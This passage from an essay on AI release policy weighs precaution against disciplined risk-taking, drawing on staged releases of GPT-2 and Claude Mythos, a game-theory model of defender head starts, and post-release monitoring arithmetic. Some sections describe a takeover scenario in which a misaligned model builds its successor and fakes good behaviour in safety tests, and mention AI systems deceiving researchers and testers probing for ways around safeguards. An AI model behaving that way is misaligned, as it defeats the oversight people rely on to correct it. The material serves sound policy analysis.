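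Withholding a model can be dangerous as well as expensive. Sunstein (2003) based his case against strong precaution on this point in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He accepted the weak version as a truism, though a useful one against people who demand proof of harm before they will act. He objected to the strong version, which calls for strict regulation of any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argued that because regulation creates risks of its own, this version forbids regulating, doing nothing and everything in between, and so leads "in no direction at all".

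Giddens takes his examples from ordinary regulation. Long trials protect patients from bad medicines but keep good ones from people who need them. Genetically modified crops might damage ecosystems, but a ban might deprive poor countries of cheaper and healthier food. In each case a supporter of precaution could argue for either side, a complaint he later made about nuclear power.

Sunstein thought that so many people find the precautionary principle helpful because they notice only some of the risks. People dislike losing something more than they like gaining its equivalent, they tend to trust nature over technology, and they worry about dangers that come easily to mind. A developer's staff could easily make the same mistake. They can picture a criminal using their model to break into a hospital's network more easily than a break-in that happens because the hospital's engineers never got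 the model and missed a flaw.

The objection is therefore a good one against any rule that considers only the dangers of release. But the risks of releasing and not releasing need not be equal, and a developer can still compare them, as Giddens's percentage principle recommends. Kaivanto's model includes any hazard that a precaution creates in the cost of taking it, which weakens the case for the precaution but still allows the comparison.

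According to the OECD, Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle applies especially when officials use the principle for high-level yes-or-no decisions, but a developer has more than two options. Sunstein also suggested matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

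Another reply is to keep the strong burden of proof but apply it only to catastrophic or irreversible harm. The principle would then not apply to most decisions, because neither option threatens a catastrophe. It gives a clear answer when only one option threatens a catastrophe, but Sunstein's objection returns when both do. Someone might argue, for instance, that withholding a powerful model would leave the world unprepared for a pandemic that the model could have helped to stop. That claim would need evidence, but a rule against risking catastrophe could not by itself determine which risk to take.

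### Harm that leaves no second attempt

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) restricts the principle to "ruin", meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone, such as the extinction of humanity. If the harm would stay local, the paper recommends ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If ruin is possible, it requires whoever proposes the activity to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

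Part of their argument is that small risks of ruin add up when repeated. Someone who takes a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin will probably survive it, and may conclude that the next such risk is just as reasonable. But after 10,000 of them the chance of ruin is 63%, and it approaches certainty as the number grows. This gives some reason for caution to companies that release a new model every few months, but it assumes that the risk does not shrink quickly enough between releases to keep the total low. If each risk were half the size of the one before, the total would never exceed two in 10,000, however many releases there were.

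They also argue that ruin is an infinite loss because it lasts forever, so any chance of it, however small, outweighs every finite benefit. But if releasing a model and withholding it both carry even a tiny chance of ruin, both have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation cannot rank them. One would still have to compare the probabilities. Kaivanto keeps all losses finite for a similar reason, and a very large finite loss is enough to push his cutoff very low.

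Taleb and colleagues are most persuasive when they argue that a clean record proves little about the risk of ruin. People normally learn about a danger from the damage it does and then prepare for the next occasion, but after ruin there is no next occasion. Even so, it can be hard to agree on which activities threaten ruin. Taleb and colleagues put genetically modified crops in this group and called for severe limits on them, but considered the harm from nuclear energy limited enough for ordinary risk management. Many people would classify the two the other way round.

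Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that nobody knows how to make the aims of a superintelligence match human interests. A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms humans at essentially every mental task. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Ethics Unwrapped summarises in *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die*, they predict that everyone will die if anyone builds one with anything like current methods. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* quotes an earlier Time article in which Yudkowsky wrote that if the first attempt goes wrong, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead".

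Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares the task with launching a space probe. NASA's Mars Observer fell silent after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers were competent and had tested the probe on the ground, but nobody could fix the valve in flight. On this view, experiments with weaker AI systems are worth doing, but like those ground tests, they do not reproduce the conditions in which the system that matters will operate.

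The critics mostly accept that a superintelligence could do irreversible damage, but argue about how much people can learn before anyone builds one. A comment on *Irretrievability* collects several of their earlier statements. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected experiments and trial and error to teach people a lot about alignment, or giving AI the right aims. Sam Marks thought that AI systems might try to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give researchers a chance to find remedies. Other commenters replied that Yudkowsky had never denied that people can learn something from weaker systems, but had asked whether they would learn enough.

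Another commenter pointed out that in a war both sides have only one attempt, and one of them usually wins. This seems right. A single attempt makes failure final but does not make it likely. To show that failure is likely, Yudkowsky and Soares also need their claim that the hardest problems will appear only once a system is too powerful to correct. Lawfare's review of their book concludes that they have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also fault the book's evidence in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the dispute, since, as they note at the start, critics accuse their own work of endangering the world.

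Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would be fatal, because the decisive test would be to build one. That is a fair reason to demand more proof before building it than before releasing an ordinary product, even for someone who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are probably wrong. It is a weaker reason to withhold today's frontier models, because developers have been able to observe these models' failures and correct at least some of them, and most of the harm people expect from them would be recoverable.

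The argument also concerns a decision that comes before release. A company that builds a superintelligence and keeps it in-house has already made its single attempt, so withholding it from the public may come too late. Caution about this danger has to start before training, or at least before internal deployment.

### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The institute's website has since listed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by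 the campaign group Ekō.

This is strong precaution with a narrow scope. Anyone who wants to build a superintelligence has to wait until others are convinced, but the standard is scientific consensus, which is lower than the complete proof that the prohibitive version demands. The second condition resembles Wingspread's call for an open and democratic process, but goes further than the public debate Giddens wanted, because the public could refuse. The statement does not cover other AI, and according to its preamble, innovative AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, offers some support for such a ban. It argues that the scientific dispute over whether AI threatens human existence could in theory justify precautionary regulation, and criticises opponents who treat the same dispute as a reason to do nothing.

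How much the ban would change depends on where superintelligence begins. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took it to prohibit anything with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence. He thought that no reasonable version would noticeably slow AI development in the next few years. That view relies on a forecast about the technology as well as a reading of the text, and it becomes less reliable with each stronger model. Because there is no clear threshold as systems become more capable, a regulator would have to decide how close to superintelligence developers may get, and would again face the choice between two errors.

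The first condition also poses a difficulty, because scientists usually reach consensus by testing things, and the ban forbids testing a superintelligence. They would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. If Christiano is right about how much such experiments can teach, the condition is demanding but achievable, but if Yudkowsky is right, the ban could become permanent unless theory improves a great deal. Supporters might reply that the evidence would then justify a permanent ban. They would still have to weigh the medical and scientific advances that humanity might give up, which is Sunstein's point, and explain how the ban would bind a country that rejected it.

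### The record of false alarms

Opponents of precaution often say that it leads governments to restrict harmless things. If that happened regularly, we would have reason to take warnings about new technologies less seriously. Hansen and Tickner tested the claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review published by the European Environment Agency in 2013. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and scientists could later say with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

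Only four of the alleged false alarms qualified as false alarms. Another 28 were real risks, including acid rain, which Giddens had used as his example of justified precaution. The science was still unsettled in 32 cases. Governments had never regulated another 11, including the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Critics had considered only one of several dangers in seven cases, and six involved a trade-off between risks.

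Nitrites in cured meat were one of the trade-offs. They prevent botulism but can form carcinogens. In 1978 American officials kept nitrites legal but ordered bacon producers to use less of them and to include an additive that blocks the harmful reaction. They then monitored the bacon, and within a year nearly all of it had no detectable amounts of these carcinogens. This looks much like disciplined risk-taking, though critics of precaution had cited the case as a baseless scare.

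Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. Their count gives good reason to distrust the lists of false alarms that critics of precaution circulate. But it doesn't show how often precaution goes wrong, because they started from cases that critics had complained about, not from a representative sample of precautionary measures. They also didn't count ignored warnings in the same way, so the count doesn't establish that false alarms are rare by comparison. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and the 32 unsettled cases leave plenty of room for that.

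A further bias would have been hard to remove. Scientists become confident that something is harmless largely by studying people who use it. If a government keeps a harmless technology off the market, that evidence may never appear, and the case will remain unsettled or never be listed at all. The same would be true of a frontier model that its developer withheld permanently.

The four confirmed false alarms also differ widely. In two of them, officials did too much. American officials urged farmers to plant extra corn in 1971 because they expected a crop disease to return in force, and in 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a suspected link to a rare nerve disease. By then doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths. One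 adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. Precaution in that case meant acting quickly on a huge scale, and waiting would have been safer.

In the third case, the sweetener saccharin stayed on sale, but American regulators required a warning label. Only the fourth case, food irradiation, involved holding back a technology. American regulators withdrew approval of irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. A World Health Organization review found irradiated food safe in 1981, and the regulators allowed irradiated spices two years later. Hansen and Tickner thought the withdrawal was reasonable given what was known, and that it did consumers little harm because better hygiene could also keep food safe. Likewise, a developer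 that withholds a harmless model will do little damage if people have a good substitute, but much more if they have none.

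## Staging access

Staged release makes the choice between releasing a model and withholding it less stark by splitting it into several decisions. The developer gives access to successively wider groups, or releases successively stronger versions, and decides after each stage whether to continue. Like a trial in a regulatory sandbox, an early stage limits the damage from a mistake and provides evidence for the next decision. How well this works depends on whether the developer would really stop after a bad result, and on what others do while it waits.

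### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI used the term "staged release" in 2019 for the way it published GPT-2, an early language model that could write fairly convincing prose. It had trained the model in four sizes and published the smallest, with 124 million parameters (weights), in February. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the intervals gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

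Four outside research organisations studied the full-size GPT-2 before OpenAI released it to the public. A team at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI cited the small gain between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed, using four ideologies, that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text.

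OpenAI released the largest version despite discouraging results on propaganda and detection. In August it had written that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. When it published the weights in November, it conceded that 95% accuracy was not enough by itself. In August it had also said that it planned to release the largest version within a few months, and that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version might change the plan. It did not specify which findings would be bad enough, so it was releasing by default. Under strong precaution the default would have been to withhold, and on this evidence the largest version might never have been released.

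In hindsight the release was probably right. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged it could not know about every threat. The staging may have made little difference. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type more than five times as large. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, justified the approach differently, telling MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had staged the release of a similar model, applauded the gradual process but questioned whether it had deserved so much fanfare.

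### From published weights to hosted access

OpenAI could not take back any weights it had published, so its early stages were safe only to the extent that the early versions were weaker. Their weakness also limited what OpenAI could learn from releasing them. If someone had misused the 355-million-parameter version, OpenAI would still have had to guess how much worse misuse of the largest version would be.

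Companies that keep their weights private now use the term "staged release" more loosely. *Staged release*, a blog post from before Mythos, describes three forms. A developer may offer a weaker version first, admit only a small number of users, or leave out features such as fine-tuning. If a developer gives a small group access to a hosted model, those users try the same model that others will get later, and the developer can monitor their use and end their access. But the developer will probably learn more about benefits than about misuse, because it has picked users who don't want to misuse the model.

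The post's author doubted that staging mattered much for hosted models, because new models were rarely much better than the last and a developer that tested well for dangers and blocked misuse well would gain little from limiting access at first. But the author also doubted that any developer yet did both well, and expected staging to matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse.

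At each stage, the developer has to decide who gets access, what it wants to learn, what result would allow the next stage, and what to do if the evidence never arrives. Giddens did not write about staging, but the two approaches would tend to lead to the following answers.

| Choice | Disciplined risk-taking | Strong precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | People who stand to gain from the model, in numbers the developer can watch | The few people needed to produce the missing evidence |
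| What the stage should teach | What the model is good for as well as what goes wrong | Whether the next group could use the model safely |
| What opens the next stage | Wider access looks worth its risk | The developer has proved its case to outsiders |
| If evidence is missing | No fixed default: compare the risks of going on and of waiting, then decide again | The gate stays shut |

The approaches differ most when evidence is missing. Strong precaution can allow a first stage, since the developer needs some way to gather evidence. But if only wide use could produce that evidence, the developer will never be allowed to widen access. Disciplined risk-taking has the opposite weakness, because a developer that earns money from every new user will seldom decide to wait unless it has named in advance a result that would make it stop.

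### Claude Mythos from February to June 2026

Anthropic's own staff were the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's system card, a published account of its abilities and risks, early signs in training suggested that it would be unusually capable. Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had done so, to get some assurance that the model would not damage its internal systems. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February. In later tests it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems without human help, and Anthropic decided to offer it only to selected organisations for cyber defence.

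According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos did not come from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but it limited access because of evidence about one particular danger. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz contrasted this with GPT-2, which OpenAI had held back on a general precautionary principle because it did not know what the model could do. Anthropic had already watched Mythos produce working attacks, so even a developer that rejected precaution would have had grounds to hesitate.

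Outsiders first heard of the model when a draft announcement leaked from a misconfigured website system, as Platformer reported in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Fortune reported in March that Anthropic was testing the model, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026).

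In its official announcement on 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and promised to report what it had learned within 90 days. Ordinary customers would have to wait for safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and Anthropic planned to try the safeguards first on a less risky model. General access therefore stayed closed by default, as it would under strong precaution, except that Anthropic itself would judge when the safeguards were good enough.

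Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and is listed by Anthropic among its external testers, gives the most detailed account of the benefits of early access. Its *The zero-days are numbered* reported that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found with an early version of Mythos Preview, compared with 22 it had found for Firefox 148 with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla was encouraged that Mythos Preview found no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. If the flaws are finite and of familiar kinds, defenders can hope to find them all, and a head start would bring a lasting benefit.

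Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 flaws high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw, but attackers usually have to combine several flaws to take over the browser because Firefox runs each site in isolation. Mozilla generally does not check whether a flaw would work in a real attack. It had also built much better tools for directing the models since its first experiments, so not all of the rise from 22 to 271 is due to Mythos. Even so, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws before the public could search the same code with the same model. More than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort.

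Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them that serious. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 of those were serious, so the model had overrated the severity of about three in ten real flaws.

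Fixing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and organisations that maintain open-source software, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Anthropic pointed out that the maintainers had had little time to respond and that it had probably missed some fixes, but accepted that it was adding work to an overloaded system. For flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives 97 fixes out of 1,596 reports.

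Anthropic had expected to help defenders find flaws. Perhaps the most useful thing it learned from this stage was that the main constraint was now people's time to check and repair them. A longer head start helps only if maintainers can use it. Paying for more maintainers might do as much good as several extra weeks of exclusive access.

On 2 June, Anthropic widened the project to fields such as power, water and healthcare. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described the model's safeguards as robust enough. Glasswing partners could move to Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version, the same day.

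Anthropic did not explain the change when it launched Fable. It may have settled for less precise safeguards. On 2 June it had wanted them to be precise as well as strong, but Fable's safeguards also caught some harmless requests. That seems a reasonable compromise, because most users got the benefits sooner. Outside testers had also spent over 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the safeguards, although Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. But Anthropic had not published in advance what the safeguards would have to withstand, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had met the standard or Anthropic had lowered it.

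After an interruption in June, Anthropic added stages that limit what users receive as well as who gets access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes plans for customers of certain security products to receive a list of flaws or a suggested patch from Mythos 5 without being able to instruct the model themselves. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers for security professionals. Individuals can apply only for the Defense Access tier, and Anthropic reviews every new applicant for the top tier with the US government. Applicants must show who they are, what work they do and how they protect their systems, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access later. Users therefore bear much of the burden of proof, which the Wingspread statement placed on whoever proposes the activity.

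### A game between developer, defender and attacker

Anthropic set the length of the defenders' head start by judgement. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tries to calculate the best length using a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first by choosing a release window, the number of weekly rounds in which only the defender has the new model. A window of zero is a public release, and under an embargo neither side gets the model. The defender and the attacker then compete for up to 48 rounds over a small number of software flaws.

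Each side takes one action a round, and most actions may fail. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which the patch takes about nine weeks to reach all users. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of it. Once the defender has shipped a patch, the attacker can also take the patch apart to learn what it fixes. A successful attack costs the defender one unit of welfare a round if nobody has installed the patch, and less as the patch spreads. The lab then maximises

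payoff = defender's welfare − (cost of delay per round × rounds of delay)

The chance that an action succeeds depends on which model the player has. Nobody has measured these chances directly, so Landolt and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to simulate a panel of five experts with different roles. The panel used benchmark results and the developers' system cards to estimate each action's weekly chance of success. The estimate for writing an exploit nearly doubled, from 0.14 with Opus 4.6 to 0.26 with Mythos Preview, while the estimate for writing a patch rose from 0.24 to 0.31.

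A player that succeeds at a step with probability p each week needs 1/p weeks on average, so the average time for a sequence of steps is the sum of their 1/p values. With Mythos, the attacker needs about 7.1 weeks to find a flaw and write an exploit, and the defender needs 10.2 weeks to find the flaw and ship a patch. If both have Mythos, the attacker is ready about three weeks before the patch is out. An attacker who still has Opus 4.6 needs 11.7 weeks, and by then the defender has usually shipped the patch.

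The paper uses different calculations for its several results on the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. In the first two rows below, each side keeps the same model throughout. The third row gives the lab's best window when there are two flaws. The last row covers 150 repetitions with one flaw, in which Landolt and colleagues varied the panel's estimates at random.

| Calculation | Defender's welfare | Attack frequency |
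|---|---|---|
| Both sides have Mythos | −13.22 | 0.34 |
| Defender has Mythos, attacker has Opus 4.6 | −9.47 | 0.26 |
| Attacker waits 24 rounds for Mythos | 3.48 higher than under public release | 0.27, against 0.34 under public release |
| Random estimates, median window of 12 rounds | 2.17 higher on average than under public release | 23% lower on average than under public release |

Giving both sides a better model barely helps the defender. When both move from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to Mythos, welfare changes only from −13.79 to −13.22, and attacks become more frequent. Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender's longer list of tasks, but the large recent gains in writing exploits must matter too, because with their estimates for GPT-4o the defender would finish first on average.

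The recommended 24 rounds come to about 168 days. The advice to allow some head start is more believable than that exact length. Some head start was best in 95% of the random repetitions for Mythos, and in at least 80% for each earlier pair of models. But those repetitions only test how far the simulated experts disagreed with one another. The same language model plays all five experts from the same documents, so they are likely to share mistakes.

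The length of the window also depends on the cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues chose 0.05 units a round, which falls within the range where the best window is neither zero nor the whole game. At that rate, 24 rounds of delay lose 1.2 units and gain 3.48. A higher cost shortens the window, and the paper offers no way to find the true value. As with Kaivanto's formula, a developer has to supply this value judgement itself. Landolt and colleagues also point out that the lab's cost of delay may differ from society's.

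The game also assumes that the attacker gets nothing until the window closes. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement and kept using it. They did not use it for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), and Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. That group may have done no harm, but a leak to a competent attacker would remove much of the benefit of waiting, while the drawbacks for the lab would remain.

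Two other simplifications in the game probably make a head start look better than it is. First, the game has a single defender, who has the model from the first round, but only about 50 organisations had Mythos in April, and Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will eventually need such tools. Second, the defender has only two flaws to fix, so it does not run out of staff, whereas the open-source maintainers did.

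Anthropic's actual window is hard to compare with the recommendation. The public launch came nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, though some partners had started several weeks earlier. But if Fable's safeguards worked, attackers still lacked Mythos's hacking abilities on 9 June, so the defenders' head start continued. The game does not include this option, where the public gets most of a model and defenders get the rest.

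### The gap between internal and public models

Delaying public release keeps a model from attackers for longer, but also from everyone else outside the group chosen for early access. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that developers should not delay public release unless they also slow down AI development and internal use.

Its main concern is that an AI might take over, either for its own ends or on behalf of a few people. In this scenario, a company first uses a model internally to do AI research, and the model helps to build its successor. If the first model has the wrong aims, the successor may have them too. Caution at public release could come too late, because by then the successor may be able to fake good behaviour in safety tests, and competition may make it very hard for the company to hold back.

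The author argues that delaying release also does harm. The company's staff work with increasingly capable AI while everyone else has an older version, which concentrates power among a few people. The public and most politicians cannot see how far the technology has advanced, and have less time to react. Outside researchers also lose a tool for studying AI safety. The author thinks that giving access to selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, secures only a small part of the benefits of a wider release.

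The early history of Mythos gives this some support. Anthropic's staff used the model for six weeks before the company announced it, and the public first learned of it from a leak. But a developer can reveal progress without releasing the model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it also published the system card, so outsiders could read about the model's abilities two months before they could use anything similar. Publication does less to address the concentration of power, because reading about a model doesn't let people use it.

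The author would have released Mythos soon after training, because its risk of global catastrophe seemed low. Anthropic also judged that risk to be low, but the two disagree about whether lesser harms justify a delay. A wave of cyberattacks on banks and hospitals could hurt a great many people without threatening civilisation, and a standard based only on global catastrophe would leave out that harm.

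The author thinks that delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and is probably harmful after that, because society will cope better with later dangers if it has met stronger models gradually. The case for public release therefore has a clear exception when the concern is human misuse over weeks or months. Anthropic chose a delay on that scale, and Landolt and colleagues recommend a similar one of 24 weeks. The essay is more persuasive against a policy of always keeping the public a generation behind. The author admits that such a policy might be the best one against misuse, but it would be expensive, and a sudden jump in public models could catch society unprepared.

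Placing restraint earlier can partly meet both concerns. Giddens's narrow exception to boldness would cover a takeover but not most cyberattacks. That suggests a strict test before a company lets a model do AI research, and a more flexible approach to public access. The author goes further and would have companies release models that can nearly automate AI research before using them for it, which would also give attackers early access. A less risky version would keep such a model out of the company's own research until outside defenders and safety researchers had worked with it. Anthropic did the reverse with Mythos, giving its staff the model after a 24-hour review, while the public waited 15 weeks for Fable.

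## Monitoring a released model

Once a hosted model is open to the public, its developer no longer chooses who uses it and learns about harm mostly through monitoring. Disciplined risk-taking lets a developer release a model before the evidence is complete because the developer expects to notice trouble early and respond, so it depends on this monitoring. Strong precaution requires proof of safety before release, and monitoring only catches what that proof missed. Poor monitoring therefore removes much of a disciplined risk-taker's reason for releasing the model when it did, while a precautionary developer loses one of several protections.

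### A plan made before release

Giddens wanted leaders to keep assessing new findings but did not say how. A developer could turn the idea into five steps and settle all of them before release.

1. Name the harms. The list should cover faults in the model itself as well as misuse by its users. For a model that works as an agent, it might include helping criminals break into networks, going beyond the user's instructions and giving harmful personal advice.

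2. Choose a signal for each harm. For break-ins, the signals might be requests that a filter flags and reports from victims or security firms. A signal is useful only if it gets worse when the harm occurs, and the developer should estimate how many incidents it would miss.

3. Fix the level that triggers action. One confirmed case may be enough for a severe harm, while a rate makes more sense for a mild and common fault. After release the developer has customers to lose, and can nearly always find a reason to treat a bad number as a fluke.

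4. Name who acts. Somebody needs the authority to narrow access or switch the model off without first persuading the people who sell it, and needs a deputy for nights and weekends.

5. Decide what to publish. The developer commits itself to releasing the figures, along with the trigger levels, before it knows whether they will be flattering. Some laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but a plan can promise more than the law requires.

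The two approaches would probably differ most over the third step. A precautionary developer would restrict access when it saw a suspicious pattern and restore it after ruling out harm. A disciplined risk-taker would also consider what users lose while access is restricted, and might wait for clearer evidence before acting if the suspected harm was mild.

### What silence proves

Suppose that a developer watches 10,000 sessions and sees no incident. If each session has the same chance p of an incident, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a silence would happen only 5% of the time:

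(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 10,000 sessions pass without an incident, the upper bound on the incident rate is about 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 10,000 sessions are too few to rule out a rate that high. At that rate, a billion sessions would produce 300,000 incidents. That might be tolerable if the incidents are rude answers, but not if they are break-ins at hospitals.

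The calculation assumes that sessions are independent, that later users resemble the earlier ones and that monitoring detects every incident. A small trusted group violates all three assumptions. If the 10,000 sessions come from 50 organisations with 200 sessions each, and incidents depend mainly on how an organisation uses the model, the trial provides closer to 50 independent observations than 10,000. The upper bound is then about 6% of organisations. Later users will also include criminals, whom the developer kept out of the trial. And if monitoring detects only one incident in ten, the bound for the original 10,000 sessions rises tenfold, to 3 in 1,000.

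The model also has to stay the same for a lack of reported faults to remain informative. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year of launching it in May 2024, and each may have introduced faults that the earlier lack of reports could not rule out.

Showing with 95% confidence that a very severe harm occurs in fewer than one session in a billion would take three billion sessions without that harm, and the model would have been released long before then. Monitoring is therefore weakest as a justification for release in the cases where Giddens seems to put restraint before boldness. The same arithmetic applies to tests before release, which limits how much this supports precaution. Ten thousand test runs without the harm are no stronger evidence than the same number of user sessions without it. A precautionary developer would need another kind of evidence, such as a demonstration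 that the model lacks the ability to do the harm, which would cover every session.

Developers can do some of the counting before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes an older model's last reply from recent conversations and has the new model write another. Automated graders then look for bad behaviour in the new replies. OpenAI recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, and later compared them with real use. It also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. In all, the study used about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed.

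The forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. A developer could use forecasts like these to set its trigger levels, but it would have to do so with care. Half of the forecasts miss by more than a factor of 1.5. If they are too low as often as they are too high, about a quarter of the real rates will exceed the forecast by more than half. With 20 kinds of behaviour, an alarm set at 1.5 times the forecast would go off about five times even if there were nothing new to find.

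Like any count, the method can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. People may also use a more capable model in new ways that do not appear in old conversations. OpenAI therefore uses the simulation in addition to tests designed to provoke rare and severe failures.

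### The price of Fable 5's safeguards

Monitoring that triggers immediate action can also affect harmless requests, as it did with Claude Fable 5. At the model's launch in June 2026, Anthropic used separate AI systems, called classifiers, to check requests for signs of misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities through distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. The classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, including some harmless ones. For the time being, most biology and chemistry questions went to the weaker model.

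Most of the interrupted sessions may well have been harmless. Suppose that one session in 1,000 was malicious, and that the classifiers caught every malicious session but triggered in exactly 5% of all sessions. They would then have interrupted 50 sessions in every 1,000, and 49 of those would have been harmless. This doesn't necessarily mean that the classifiers were bad, since an imperfect test for something rare produces mostly false alarms.

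Each false alarm did fairly little damage because the user still received an answer. The testing company Vals AI rated Fable only 5% above Opus 4.8 overall, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). But an average over many subjects probably understates the loss in the subjects the classifiers covered. According to the same article, businesses might struggle to defend their networks with Fable, just as hackers might struggle to attack them with it.

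Later figures suggest that the safeguards became less of a burden on users. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The effect on the overall rate depends on what share of fallbacks concerned biology. If half did, a rate of 5% would drop to about 2.9%. The software vendor Waxell reports that the next version, Fable 5.1, scored 55.8% with its full safeguards on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, while the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Both use the same underlying model, so the gap of about five points is a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance on that kind of work.

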